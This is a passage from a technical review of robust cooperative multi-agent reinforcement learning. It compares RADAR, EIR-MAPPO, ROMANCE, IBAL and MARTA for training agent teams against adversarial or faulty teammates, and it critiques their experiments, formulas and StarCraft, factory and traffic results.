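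The effect of a wrong guess depended on the learning algorithm. With QMIX, every version completed more than half its jobs as long as adversaries made up no more than half the team. With independent Q-learning in the eight-agent factory, agents trained at 75% completed over 60% of their jobs when at least half the team was adversarial, but every version did rather poorly when the share was smaller. Some of this may have little to do with robustness, because independent learners trained without adversaries completed no jobs in that factory and so had not learned even the ordinary task.

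The normal agents in ARTS tended to avoid all other agents. This makes sense when three quarters of the others are trying to block the way, but it wastes time when they aren't. They learned this loose response, described in the first section, at a much higher deviation rate than they later encountered.

### Drawing a new share each time

*Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to choose a share. Its method, RADAR, trains in phases of ten episodes.

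1. The program draws an antagonist ratio uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps it for the phase.
2. Before each episode, it picks that share of the team at random, rounding up, and switches those agents to their adversarial policies.
3. The team plays for 50 time steps.
4. After an odd-numbered phase, the program updates the normal policies and leaves the adversarial ones frozen. After an even-numbered phase, it does the reverse.

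In a team of four, rounding up makes one, two, three and four adversaries equally likely. If the procedure is followed literally, it never trains a fully normal team, and a quarter of its phases contain no normal agent. Rounding down would produce a fully normal team in a quarter of the phases.

RADAR also has to work out how much each agent contributed to the result. It builds on VDN, the summing method from the Hanabi experiments. A single sum over both sides would be useless, because one side's gain is the other's loss and the total is always zero. RADAR therefore keeps a separate sum for each side. For $n$ normal agents in a team of $N$, the normal agents' estimates should satisfy

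$$\sum_{i\ \text{normal}} Q_i=\mathbb E\left[\frac{n}{N}\,G\right],$$

where $G$ is the normal agents' discounted future reward. The adversaries' estimates add up to the negative of the same quantity. A plain sum works for any number of agents, whereas QMIX needs a fixed number.

Phan and colleagues included the factor $n/N$ to keep episodes with few adversaries, in which rewards are larger, from dominating training. As printed, the factor seems to make those episodes more dominant. If three normal agents out of four can expect 8 points and one normal agent out of four can expect 2, the factor changes the two sums to 6 and 0.5, raising the ratio between them from four to twelve.

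### Scores with and without adversaries

Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in factories with four or sixteen agents and in a hunting game with four or eight predators, where a capture requires one predator on the prey's square and another within sight of it. They trained each method in 20 runs of 2 million steps.

The test partners all came from separate training runs. In one test, unfamiliar normal agents replaced half the team. In others, adversaries replaced a quarter, a half or three quarters of it. The worst case is the lowest score in any of these tests. All scores are per remaining agent, so a team doesn't lose points just for having fewer normal members.

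The paper shows the results as learning curves. This is how RADAR compared with three methods that trained without adversaries:

| Task | With unfamiliar normal partners | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting, 4 agents | Slightly behind | About level |
| Hunting, 8 agents | Slightly behind | Best |
| Factory, 4 agents | Slightly behind | Best |
| Factory, 16 agents | Best | Best |

The small deficits in the middle column suggest that RADAR reduces reward modestly, although the agents hadn't trained with those partners, so the column doesn't quite measure nominal reward. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adversaries, because the other methods use different learning algorithms. It may favour RADAR too, because RADAR produced the test adversaries and they may resemble the ones its agents trained against.

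A version of RADAR with the share fixed at zero is a better control because it uses the same algorithm. In the factories, full RADAR beat this version whenever the test team contained adversaries, and in the sixteen-agent factory it also did so when there were none.

Results with other fixed shares show that guessing the share can be unreliable. Training with half the team adversarial did worse on average than training with no adversaries in the four-agent factory, but clearly better in the sixteen-agent one, although the agents' tasks were the same. Leaving just one normal agent gave the fastest early progress, but performance fell as the adversaries learned to block that agent completely, which left it little reward to learn from. RADAR's random share wasn't always the best choice, but it came first or second throughout the factory tests.

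Methods trained without adversaries had an especially poor worst case in the sixteen-agent factory. Phan and colleagues found this surprising, since a larger team has more members to make up for a failure. But the tests fixed the share of adversaries, so larger teams also contained more of them. At three quarters, the sixteen-agent factory had twelve adversaries, compared with three in the four-agent factory.

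### Treating loyalty as a hidden type

The ARTS agents avoided everybody because they couldn't tell who was on their side. Their networks saw only the current observation, so an agent that had just been blocked had no record of who had done it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, gave agents a way to work this out during the episode. ("Byzantine" is a term from computing for failures in which an unknown member of a group may do anything at all.)

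In the EIR-MAPPO method, each agent has a hidden type, loyal or corrupted, that stays fixed for the episode. Half the training episodes have an entirely loyal team. In the other half, a learned adversary controls one agent chosen at random. In a team of four, each agent is therefore corrupted in one episode out of eight.

Let $\theta$ stand for the types of all the agents and $H_t$ for everything the learner has observed and done by step $t$. After a new observation $o_t$, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief

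$$P(\theta\mid H_t)\;\propto\;P(o_t\mid\theta,H_{t-1})\,P(\theta\mid H_{t-1}).$$

So the learner comes to suspect a teammate whose behaviour would be more likely from a corrupted agent than from a loyal one. Applying the rule exactly requires the teammates' policies, which the learner doesn't have after training. Li and colleagues instead train a network with memory to estimate the belief from the learner's observations. The true types are available during training and can be used to correct the estimates.

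The learner's policy takes this belief as an extra input. The adversary trains at the same time but gets five or ten updates for each update of the loyal agents, so those agents practise against something close to the most harmful response to their current behaviour.

Li and colleagues distinguish two goals. *Ex ante* training maximises the average reward over the types as they occur in the training data, and they place both of Phan and colleagues' methods in this category. *Ex interim* training maximises the average over the types as they now appear likely:

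$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim P(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta\Big]
\qquad\text{versus}\qquad
\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim P(\theta\mid H_t)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta\Big].$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the team's expected reward given the types, $\pi$ is the loyal agents' policy and $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's.

### What inference is worth

The tight and loose responses from the first section show the difference. Suppose an episode lasts 20 rounds and half of all partners are corrupted. As before, the tight response earns an average of 10 per round with a loyal partner and 0 with a corrupted one, while the loose response earns 8 and 6.

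A learner that can't tell the partners apart has to use the same response for both, and at these odds the loose response is better. With a loyal partner, the loose response lowers the score by 2 points per round, or 40 over the episode.

Now suppose the learner can watch for strange behaviour, which a corrupted partner shows in 60% of rounds and a loyal one in 10%, whatever the learner does. A round with strange behaviour multiplies the odds of corruption by 6, and a round without it multiplies them by 4/9. The tight response is better when the chance of corruption is below 25%. The learner starts with that chance at 50%, so it plays loose. The chance falls to 31% after one round without strange behaviour and 16% after two, so the learner plays tight from the third round.

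Averaging over everything the learner might see gives these totals for 20 rounds:

| Learner | Loyal partner | Corrupted partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tight | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always loose | 160 | 120 | 140 |
| Infers the type | 193 | 117 | 155 |
| Is told the type | 200 | 120 | 160 |

Inference reduces the loss of reward from 40 points to 7 and lowers protection by only 3 points. The 7- and 3-point losses come from the first few rounds and from later misleading behaviour, such as an odd action by a loyal partner.

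### Rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments

Li and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks. In a matching game lasting 100 rounds, two agents have to choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. The learner can agree on a pattern with a loyal partner, but against an adversary it can only choose at random and succeed half the time. In a foraging task, four agents on a grid gather food that one agent may not be able to lift alone. In StarCraft II, four marines fight three enemy marines.

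The StarCraft set-up avoids the main problem with Lin and colleagues' early demonstration, in which losing one unit left the team outnumbered. The three uncorrupted marines still face three opponents, and the corrupted one can't shoot its own side. In the foraging task, Li and colleagues turned collisions off so that an adversary couldn't win by blocking the way, as one could in Phan and colleagues' factory.

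After training, the researchers froze the team and trained a new adversary against each agent in turn, for each of five training runs. They gave the highest achievable reward under such an attack as 50 in the matching game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. EIR-MAPPO came close to all three. It far outperformed every ordinary competing method and did as well as a version given the agents' true types. With normal partners, its reward was about the same as that of MAPPO trained without adversaries.

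However, that loss of reward is small partly because of how they chose which agents to test. During training, they saved versions that had become more robust without losing reward in normal teams. This is a sensible way to pick an agent to deploy, but it excludes versions that lost a lot of reward before the comparison begins.

EIR-MAPPO's closest competitor was an *ex ante* version with the same adversarial training but no belief. In StarCraft, its marines sometimes split their fire between two enemies instead of killing one at a time. In one game, the corrupted marine advanced as if to help, two damaged marines fell back, and a badly hurt teammate, left exposed, died. The marines with beliefs concentrated their fire and rotated damaged units out of danger.

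This comparison probably overstates the need for an explicit belief. The policy networks had no memory, so removing the belief network also removed the agents' record of past events. A policy with a good memory, trained on the same mixture of teams, could in principle learn to infer loyalty without a separate network. In Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen tasks, agents with memory learned to judge how far to rely on a partner without a label for its competence. Li and colleagues' results show that using past behaviour helps, but not that agents need to turn it into an explicit probability.

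### Deviations too brief or too mild to recognise

Li and colleagues prove that, as the length of an episode approaches infinity, their *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one for any fixed assignment of types. The proof relies on the belief about types converging to the truth. This takes time, so the guarantee doesn't cover the first few steps, when one harmful action may already have decided the outcome.

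A brief fault late in the episode can be worse than an early one. In the 20-round example, suppose the partner behaves normally for ten rounds and then starts doing something odd every round. After the ten normal rounds, the learner puts the chance of corruption at about 0.03%, and this estimate rises above 25% only after four odd rounds. If the fault lasts four rounds or fewer, the learner plays tight and earns nothing in those rounds, just as it would have without training for faults.

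The training data cause this overconfidence. In every episode, an agent that starts out loyal stays loyal, so ten good rounds are strong evidence about the eleventh. If the learner instead expected a loyal partner to have a 5% chance of failing each round, its suspicion would never fall so low, and one odd action would make it play loose. But it would also play loose after a loyal partner's occasional odd actions. It would do this in about a fifth of rounds, lowering the score by an average of 0.4 points per round.

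A learned adversary may also cooperate at first and attack later. Li and colleagues' adversary could learn to do this because it trains against agents that respond to their beliefs. It still has to help the team while it builds trust, which limits the total damage.

Mild deviations are hard to recognise for a different reason. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, point out that less harmful attacks also tend to look less abnormal to teammates. They prove a lower limit on how much two policies for the corrupted agent must differ if they lead to different team rewards. With $\gamma$ as the discount factor and rewards no larger than 1 in size,

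$$\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_1\,\|\,\rho_2)\big]\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{2}\,\big|V_1-V_2\big|^2 .$$

The left side is the average evidence per step that the agent is following $\rho_1$ rather than $\rho_2$, for an observer who can see its actions and knows both policies. At $\gamma=0.99$, an attack that loses the team 50 points must produce at least 0.125 units of evidence per step. At that rate, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 in about 24 steps. If the attack loses the team 5 points, the guaranteed rate is a hundred times lower and reaching 20 to 1 could take 2,400 steps, though failing to notice a mild attack also does less harm.

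Kazari and Dán's main objection to Li and colleagues concerns the choice of adversary. Training against only the most harmful one can leave agents unprepared for a teammate that is faulty or has some other goal. Their method, BATPAL, divides adversaries into grades according to how much damage they do to an ordinary team:

$$\text{severity}=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

$V$ is the ordinary team's reward with this adversary, $V_{\max}$ is its reward with no adversary, and $V_{\min}$ is its reward with the most harmful adversary. BATPAL trains a worst-case adversary within each grade, and the learner has to infer both who is corrupted and how severely. It outperformed earlier methods against many kinds of attack. But the types still can't change during an episode, so a learner trained this way could be just as slow to notice a loyal partner that fails partway through.

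### Faults that move between agents

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared Li and colleagues' method with a rival method. Li and colleagues' method did as well as the rival when one fixed agent kept failing, but did worse when the faulty agent could change at every step. Li and colleagues had already described intermittent attacks as a straightforward extension of their work, but they didn't test any. The assumption that the faulty agents stay the same remains common. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), for example, studies an unknown but fixed group of corrupted agents.

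The extension is mathematically straightforward. If at most one of $N$ agents is faulty at a time, there are still only $N+1$ possibilities to track, plus a probability that the fault moves. Training would have to include episodes in which faults start, stop and move between agents, so that the learner learns how quickly old evidence becomes unreliable.

The harder problem is that evidence about which agent is faulty becomes less useful when the fault moves more often. If a fault stays with one agent for 20 steps, the learner can use a few of them to identify it and the rest to work around it, but if the fault moves every two steps, the learner has barely identified the faulty agent before another one fails. In the extreme case, where each step's fault is independent of the last, past behaviour doesn't help predict which agent will fail next. The learner then has to choose one response for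 all its partners, as it does under random replacement at every step.

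## Random against targeted failures of a teammate in StarCraft and other team tasks

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced M3DDPG, which trains each agent as though all the others would act as harmfully as possible at every step. M3DDPG approximates those harmful actions by moving the others' real actions a small distance in the direction that most lowers the agent's expected reward.

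In Hanabi, replacing a partner's actions at random worked better than always forcing its lowest-rated action. Few teammates are that bad, so later methods let an adversary interfere only occasionally and train it to choose when. This takes much more work than random replacement. Two methods, ROMANCE and MARTA, allow a comparison between random and targeted failures in other team tasks.

### A limited number of attacks

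Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe ROMANCE in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*. They trained StarCraft teams against attackers that can override at most $K$ actions per battle, with $K$ between four and eight depending on the map. Only overrides that change something count towards the limit:

$$\sum_t\sum_i \mathbf 1\{\hat a_t^i\neq a_t^i\}\;\le\;K,$$

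where $a_t^i$ is the action that unit $i$ chose at step $t$ and $\hat a_t^i$ is the one it carried out.

At each step the attacker is given the number of attacks it has left and either picks one unit to attack or leaves the team alone. An attacked unit always takes the action that its own network rates lowest, so the attacker learns only which unit to attack and when.

If five units fight for 50 steps, they make 250 decisions, and eight attacks change only about 3% of them, roughly a tenth of the perturbation rates that worked in Overcooked. Suppose only ten of the 250 decisions can swing the battle. Eight random attacks would hit 0.32 of these on average, and would hit two or more in about 4% of battles. A learned attacker could aim all eight at them. A team trained against random attacks with the same limit might therefore hardly ever practise the situations that matter.

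A learned attacker has its own weakness, which is using up its attacks at the start. Yuan and colleagues discourage this with a penalty for straying from a reference policy $p_{\text{ref}}$ that rarely attacks. The attacker $v$ maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(-R_t-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(v(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker's choices depart from the reference. The solution gives each choice $i$ a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(i)\,e^{Q(s,i)/\lambda}$, where $Q(s,i)$ is what the attacker expects to gain from it in the long run.

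Suppose the reference policy attacks each of five units 2% of the time and holds back the other 90%. The attacker then becomes more likely to attack a particular unit than to hold back only if attacking gains it more than $\lambda\ln 45$, or about $3.8\lambda$, over holding back. The penalty thus works much like subtracting a set amount from the attacker's reward for each attack, in addition to the fixed limit.

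### Many attackers instead of one

A team trained against a single attacker may learn to handle only that attacker's habits. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive of attackers and repeats the following cycle many times.

1. The program selects several attackers from the archive, favouring those that cost the team the most reward.
2. These attackers play against the current team, which stays frozen. The program updates them to do more damage and to differ more from one another.
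3. The program compares each updated attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If the two differ enough, the new attacker joins. Otherwise the program keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, its oldest member drops out.
4. The attackers stay frozen while the team trains against them with QMIX.

Keeping old attackers helps because a team can forget how to deal with an attack that it no longer meets.

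The pressure to differ comes from a diversity term. In states where at least one of the $m$ selected attackers strikes, the program averages their probabilities into a single policy $\bar v$ and computes

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(v_j(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\bar v(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

This is zero if all the attackers would do the same thing and reaches its maximum of $\ln m$ if no two would ever make the same choice. In a test on one map, the team won less often when the term had little or no weight, and all the larger weights that Yuan and colleagues tried gave similar results.

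### Win rates in three conditions

Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with ordinary QMIX and three other ways of training a QMIX team. One used random attacks. Another, RARL, used a single learned attacker that trained in alternation with the team. The third, RAP, drew attackers from a learned population but had no diversity term. The test battles took place on six maps, with five training runs per method. These are the average win rates over the six maps, in per cent:

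| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95.3 | 74.6 | 32.4 |
| Random attacks | 96.4 | 76.3 | 53.5 |
| One learned attacker (RARL) | 87.4 | 69.4 | 57.7 |
| Several learned attackers (RAP) | 93.7 | 80.0 | 69.7 |
| Diverse, evolving attackers (ROMANCE) | 96.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 |

The first column gives the loss in reward, which is close to zero for both ROMANCE and random attacks. Without attacks, ROMANCE's win rate ranged from 3.9 points below ordinary QMIX's on one map to 5.1 points above it on two others. Yuan and colleagues suggest that disturbances can improve exploration during training, which might explain the gains.

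The ROMANCE teams' behaviour suggests why they lost so little performance in normal battles. On a map with a healing aircraft, ordinary teammates kept advancing when an attacker dragged one of their heavy infantry away, and the team suffered badly. The ROMANCE team fell back and waited for the missing unit. When the attacker interfered with the healer, healthy units moved forward to shield the dying ones until they could be healed. These responses begin only after something has visibly gone wrong, so they don't reduce performance in a normal battle. The handover robot from the first section likewise lost almost no performance by learning to wait for a late partner.

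Training against one learned attacker lowered performance by 7.9 points. More than a third of that drop came from a single map, where results varied greatly between training runs. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the pessimism of preparing for the worst case.

Random training raised the win rate under learned attacks (last column) by 21 points, about 40% of the improvement that ROMANCE achieved. In Yuan and colleagues' table, randomly trained teams won more often under learned attacks than ordinary teams did on every map. This contradicts the conclusion they draw from their learning curves, that random perturbation has no effect on tasks where attackers exist.

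They also did nearly as well as RARL teams under learned attacks, and clearly better in the other two conditions. By the threshold formula from the first section, training against a single learned attacker is better only if learned attacks occur in more than about 68% of battles ($9.0/(9.0+4.2)$). A training adversary therefore needs more than good timing. Most of ROMANCE's lead over random training comes from using many different adversaries. Under learned attacks, RAP scores 12 points higher than RARL, and ROMANCE scores 13 points higher than RAP.

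Surprisingly, random training barely helped against random attacks, which are what it prepares teams for. The gain averaged 1.7 points, and on two maps the randomly trained teams did worse than ordinary ones. ROMANCE teams won 83% of these battles, so training can make up for at least some lost shots. Random training may have taught teams so little because, as in the example with ten critical decisions, random attacks rarely put the team in a situation where its response mattered.

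### How many extra attacks can a team absorb?

Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of attacks during testing, on a map with five units on each side. All the robust teams had trained with a limit of eight attacks. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Training | 6 attacks | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 59.2 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Random attacks | 69.3 | 48.3 | 25.5 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
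| RARL | 72.7 | 56.1 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.6 |
| RAP | 81.7 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 25.8 | 14.0 |
| ROMANCE | 89.9 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 48.6 | 41.5 |

An ordinary team won 59% of its battles under six attacks. Randomly trained teams fell to about that level at seven attacks (56.8%), and ROMANCE teams at eleven (57.4%). On this map, random training let a team withstand about one more attack at a similar win rate, and ROMANCE about five more.

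No team's win rate collapsed suddenly above the training limit, so a designer who somewhat underestimates how many failures will occur can still get most of the benefit.

### Whose attackers were in the test?

Yuan and colleagues used ROMANCE's own procedure to generate the learned attackers in these tests. The attackers came from separate runs, so the ROMANCE teams hadn't met them before, but unlike the RARL and RAP teams, they had trained against attackers produced the same way. This probably exaggerates ROMANCE's lead in the last column. The random attacks are fairer to all the methods, and under them ROMANCE's lead over random training is 7 points rather than 30, with a statistically significant difference on only two of the six maps.

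*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains teams against an attacker that targets one unit after another. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) introduced a new type of attack and found that these teams often did well against the type of attack they had trained against but much worse against the new one.

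It is also not entirely clear what "random" means in the ROMANCE experiments. Yuan and colleagues say that their random attacker picks its victim at random and that all their attackers use the same rule for the forced action. If that includes the random attacker, its victims still took their lowest-rated action. The comparison would then be between random and learned timing, and would not include the random replacement actions used in Overcooked.

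The action QMIX rates lowest may not be the most harmful one. QMIX learns reliable values mainly for the actions it is likely to choose, so its estimates for bad actions can be poor. Lee and colleagues observed that attackers guided by these estimates often made a unit move back and forth. Their own attacker instead made units retreat, which did more to break up the team.

IBAL finds such actions by measuring how much one part of the team influences the other. At the start of each episode, it randomly splits the team into a smaller and a larger group. It hides from each group the parts of its observations that depend most on the other. With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with the ones that carry the least information about what the larger group is doing. The maximum for this probability rises whenever the team's success rate passes a threshold, so the disturbances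 become more frequent as the team improves. ROMANCE's limit stays the same throughout training.

Lee and colleagues trained teams with several methods, including random actions, ROMANCE and IBAL, and tested them on the same six maps. IBAL teams did best under most of the attacks and also when one or two units were missing from the start.

Some of their smaller experiments directly compare random disturbances with chosen ones, although the disturbances affect what units see rather than what they do. In battles of eight marines with one missing, teams trained with randomly hidden observations did better than ordinary teams but worse than teams trained with the program choosing what to hide.

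Another experiment favours randomness. The program always picked the same parts of the observations, but treated them in three different ways. Teams then played with one unit missing, and their win rates were as follows:

| Disturbance in training | Eight marines | Mixed team with healer |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the information | 88.4 ± 3.3 | 88.7 ± 7.2 |
| Add random noise | 78.1 ± 13.3 | 71.9 ± 22.1 |
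| Add noise calculated to mislead | 38.5 ± 7.4 | 77.6 ± 3.6 |

On the eight-marine map, training with noise calculated to mislead prepared the team far worse than training with random noise. On the other map, the results with random noise varied too much to tell the two apart. The disturbance that most harms the current policy is therefore not necessarily the most useful one for training.

### Paying for each failure

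MARTA, short for Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm, puts a price on failures. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* and revised the work in February 2026. It divides the adversary's job between two policies:

- The Switcher looks at the state and decides whether an agent should fail now, and which one.
- The Adversary controls the failing agent. It can be a learned policy that minimises the team's reward, or it can simply act at random.

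This separation allows failures to be well timed while the actions are random, which is a reasonable model of a sensor that breaks at a bad moment. A failure ends with a fixed probability at each step. Mguni and colleagues tried probabilities between 0.5 and 0.95, so a failure lasts two steps or less on average. But the Switcher can immediately pick the same agent again and so produce long deviations, which independent noise almost never produces.

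The Switcher pays a cost $c$ for each step at which it makes an agent fail. It maximises

$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(R_t+c\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{an agent fails at }t\}\big)\Big].$$

Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected future value of joint action $a$ in state $s$. Causing a failure is worthwhile for the Switcher when the damage exceeds the price:

$$\max_{a}Q(s,a)\;-\;\min_{i,\,a^i}\;\max_{a^{-i}}Q(s,a^i,a^{-i})\;>\;c.$$

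The first term is the team's value if every agent works properly. The second is its value if one agent $i$ takes an action $a^i$, both chosen to harm the team most, and the others respond with their best actions $a^{-i}$.

Consider cars crossing a junction, and suppose that a failure costs the team 0.1 points on an empty road, 2 points where cars enter and 10 points in the middle of the crossing. The cost then determines what the team practises:

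| Cost $c$ | Where the Switcher makes cars fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everywhere |
| 1 | Entrances and the crossing |
| 5 | The crossing only |
| 20 | Nowhere |

At $c=0$, triggering a failure never leaves the Switcher worse off, because the Adversary could always choose the action that the car would have taken. Training then resembles M3DDPG's, except that only one agent fails at a time, and Mguni and colleagues warn that training this way can make the team too cautious. When $c$ exceeds the harm that any failure could do, the Switcher triggers none and MARTA becomes ordinary training. At values between these extremes, the team prepares only for failures that would do serious harm.

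### A budget instead of a price

To choose the cost $c$ sensibly, a designer has to know roughly how much failures reduce reward. MARTA-B, a variant of the method, replaces the cost with a fixed number of failures, as ROMANCE does. It adds the number remaining to the Switcher's input state, so the Switcher can learn to save failures for later.

A penalty per failure and a budget of failures have different effects as the team improves. Suppose practice reduces the damage from a failure in the crossing from 10 points to 4. With a penalty of 5, the Switcher stops causing failures there, and the team gets no further practice at them unless its skill slips again. A Switcher with a budget will still use its remaining failures wherever the team is now weakest. A penalty therefore suits a designer who wants to ignore damage below a certain level, while a budget suits one who knows roughly how many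 failures to expect.

### What the minimax result establishes

Mguni and colleagues prove that the contest between the team and the Switcher has a single minimax value in each state. This is the team's expected reward when it responds as well as possible and the Switcher does as much harm as its costs allow. The value satisfies

$$v(s)=\min\Big\{\,c+\min_{i,\,a^i}\max_{a^{-i}}Q(s,a^i,a^{-i}),\ \ \max_a Q(s,a)\Big\},$$

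where $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. The proof shows that applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for $v$ always brings them closer together, leaving a gap of at most $\gamma$ times the original one. If two different solutions existed, applying it would have to leave the gap between them unchanged and also shrink it, which is impossible. Repeating the calculation from any initial guess leads to the solution.

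The paper lists three assumptions. The states follow a stationary, ergodic process, which roughly means that its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. The reward has a finite mean square. And the Switcher causes only finitely many failures in total.

The first and last of these are hard to reconcile. In a stationary, ergodic process, any set of states with positive probability recurs infinitely often. A Switcher that reacts to the state would therefore cause either infinitely many failures or none. This doesn't affect the proof that the value is unique, which needs only discounting and bounded rewards.

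The formula's value can be higher than the reward any real team could secure. In the formula, the healthy agents choose their actions after the failing agent's action is known. Suppose a faulty agent goes left or right, and its teammate earns 1 point for going the same way. The formula gives the team a value of 1, but if the two move at the same time, as they do in the experiments, an adversary can hold the teammate to 0.5 on average. The formula also adds $c$ to the value at every failure, although the team never receives it as reward.

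Mguni and colleagues also prove convergence when values are approximated by weighted sums of fixed features. Neither proof covers neural networks, which the experiments use.

### MARTA's gains over the base algorithms

The 2025 experiments cover three tasks. In Traffic Junction, cars must cross a grid without colliding. In foraging, agents must combine their strength to collect food. In the pursuit task, several agents chase one that tries to escape. At each step an agent fails with probability $p$, between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the experiment.

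The table gives the average score over the last five evaluations, for three training runs per method. The last column gives the difference divided by its standard error, calculated from the reported spread between runs.

| Task and base algorithm | Base | With MARTA | Gain | Difference ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, QMIX | −54.2 | −48.2 | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| Traffic, VDN | −40.1 | −24.9 | 37.8% | 11 |
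| Foraging, QMIX | 0.65 | 0.94 | 44.6% | 1.8 |
| Foraging, VDN | 0.94 | 0.97 | 3.2% | 2.5 |
| Pursuit, QMIX | 395 | 480 | 21.4% | 4.9 |
| Pursuit, MADDPG | 267 | 298 | 11.2% | 4.6 |

MARTA does better in every row, which is decent evidence that it helps. But the largest percentage gain, 44.6% in foraging, is the least certain, because the QMIX runs varied hugely and VDN scored 0.94 on the same task without MARTA, even though its agents failed twice as often. Base QMIX's low score therefore looks more like a failure to learn foraging than a lack of robustness. The 37.8% gain in Traffic Junction is much more convincing.

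The February 2026 revision adds tests on StarCraft, where MARTA improved on its base algorithm by 114.9% on a small map and 9.3% on a larger one. The first figure partly reflects how badly the base algorithm did, since a score can more than double only if it starts below half of the maximum. Mguni and colleagues argue that one failure matters more in a small team, which would leave more room for improvement. But in foraging with only two agents, MARTA did worse than plain QMIX, presumably because no agent was left to make up for the failed one.

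According to the main text of the 2025 paper, Mguni and colleagues report each team's best checkpoint, the saved version with the highest average score. Picking the best of many noisy measurements inflates scores, most of all for methods whose training is erratic. The numbers in the table avoid this because they average the last five evaluations.

QMIX, VDN and MADDPG have no special means of handling faults, but in the 2025 experiments they trained with faults in which the failing agent acted at random, while MARTA trained with worst-case faults. The table is therefore more relevant to the choice between random and targeted failures than a comparison with ordinary training would be. But Mguni and colleagues state that each team was tested with the same kind of fault it trained with. Taken literally, this means the MARTA teams faced a harder test and their real advantage is larger than the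 one in the table.

The default cost of causing a failure was zero in these experiments, so the Switcher had no reason to limit failures, and the gains are little evidence of whether adding a cost helps. In a separate test in Traffic Junction, raising the cost steadily reduced the number of failures the Switcher caused. Mguni and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between unnecessary disruption and robustness, but they don't recommend a particular cost.

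Mguni and colleagues also don't report how MARTA teams score when nothing fails, so we don't know how much reward the training sacrifices. As they raised the probability of failure in Traffic Junction, QMIX's score dropped quickly while MARTA's stayed level. MARTA's team could have learned to respond to failures as they occur, or it could always drive as if any car might fail, which is the loose response from the first section. We would need a score without faults to tell which. ROMANCE's results show that targeted training need not lower that score, but its attackers were limited to eight actions per battle, whereas MARTA's Switcher had no such limit.

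### Random timing and moving faults

The revised paper tests the Switcher's timing by replacing it with a random trigger. Teams trained with the random trigger did worse than those trained with the real Switcher. This agrees with ROMANCE's lead over random attacks, with the advantage that the rest of the method stays the same. The test isolates timing only if the two triggers cause about the same number of failures, since otherwise one team gets more practice at handling them.

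A map of the Switcher's choices in Traffic Junction shows failures clustered at crossings, at entrances and exits, and at corners where cars merge into heavy traffic. This suggests that a random trigger tests these places too rarely. The Switcher was given no information that they were dangerous. In a task this easy to picture, a designer could have guessed most of them and raised the perturbation rate there by hand, as a simple compromise between uniform noise and a learned adversary. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Mguni and colleagues tried this.

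MARTA is also the method that beat EIR-MAPPO when faults moved between agents. This was MARTA's only comparison with a method built for faulty teammates. MARTA had an advantage because its Switcher can move faults between agents during training, whereas EIR-MAPPO's training keeps them with one agent for the whole episode. Testing whether the Switcher's choice of when faults occur helps would require training EIR-MAPPO with faults that move at random and repeating the comparison.

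## When training against a harmful partner teaches the wrong response

ROMANCE limits how often its attackers may act, and MARTA can penalise its adversary for each failure. Without such restraints, a partner that tries to do harm may leave the learner nothing useful to do. In a contest, the learner will later face opponents that try to lower its score, but in a cooperative task the partner shares the reward, so the most harmful partner is one that ruins the task for everyone. RADAR's adversaries did much the same when they faced a single normal agent in the factory.

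### A game with a hopeless column

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, reduce the problem to a game with one move. The learner picks a row, its partner picks a column, and both receive the number where they meet. Lauffer and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

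Suppose the learner has settled on A in self-play, with a partner that plays C. The learner will do badly with a stranger who expects B, because the stranger will play D and both will get 0. An adversary could expose this weakness by playing D, but playing E does more damage.

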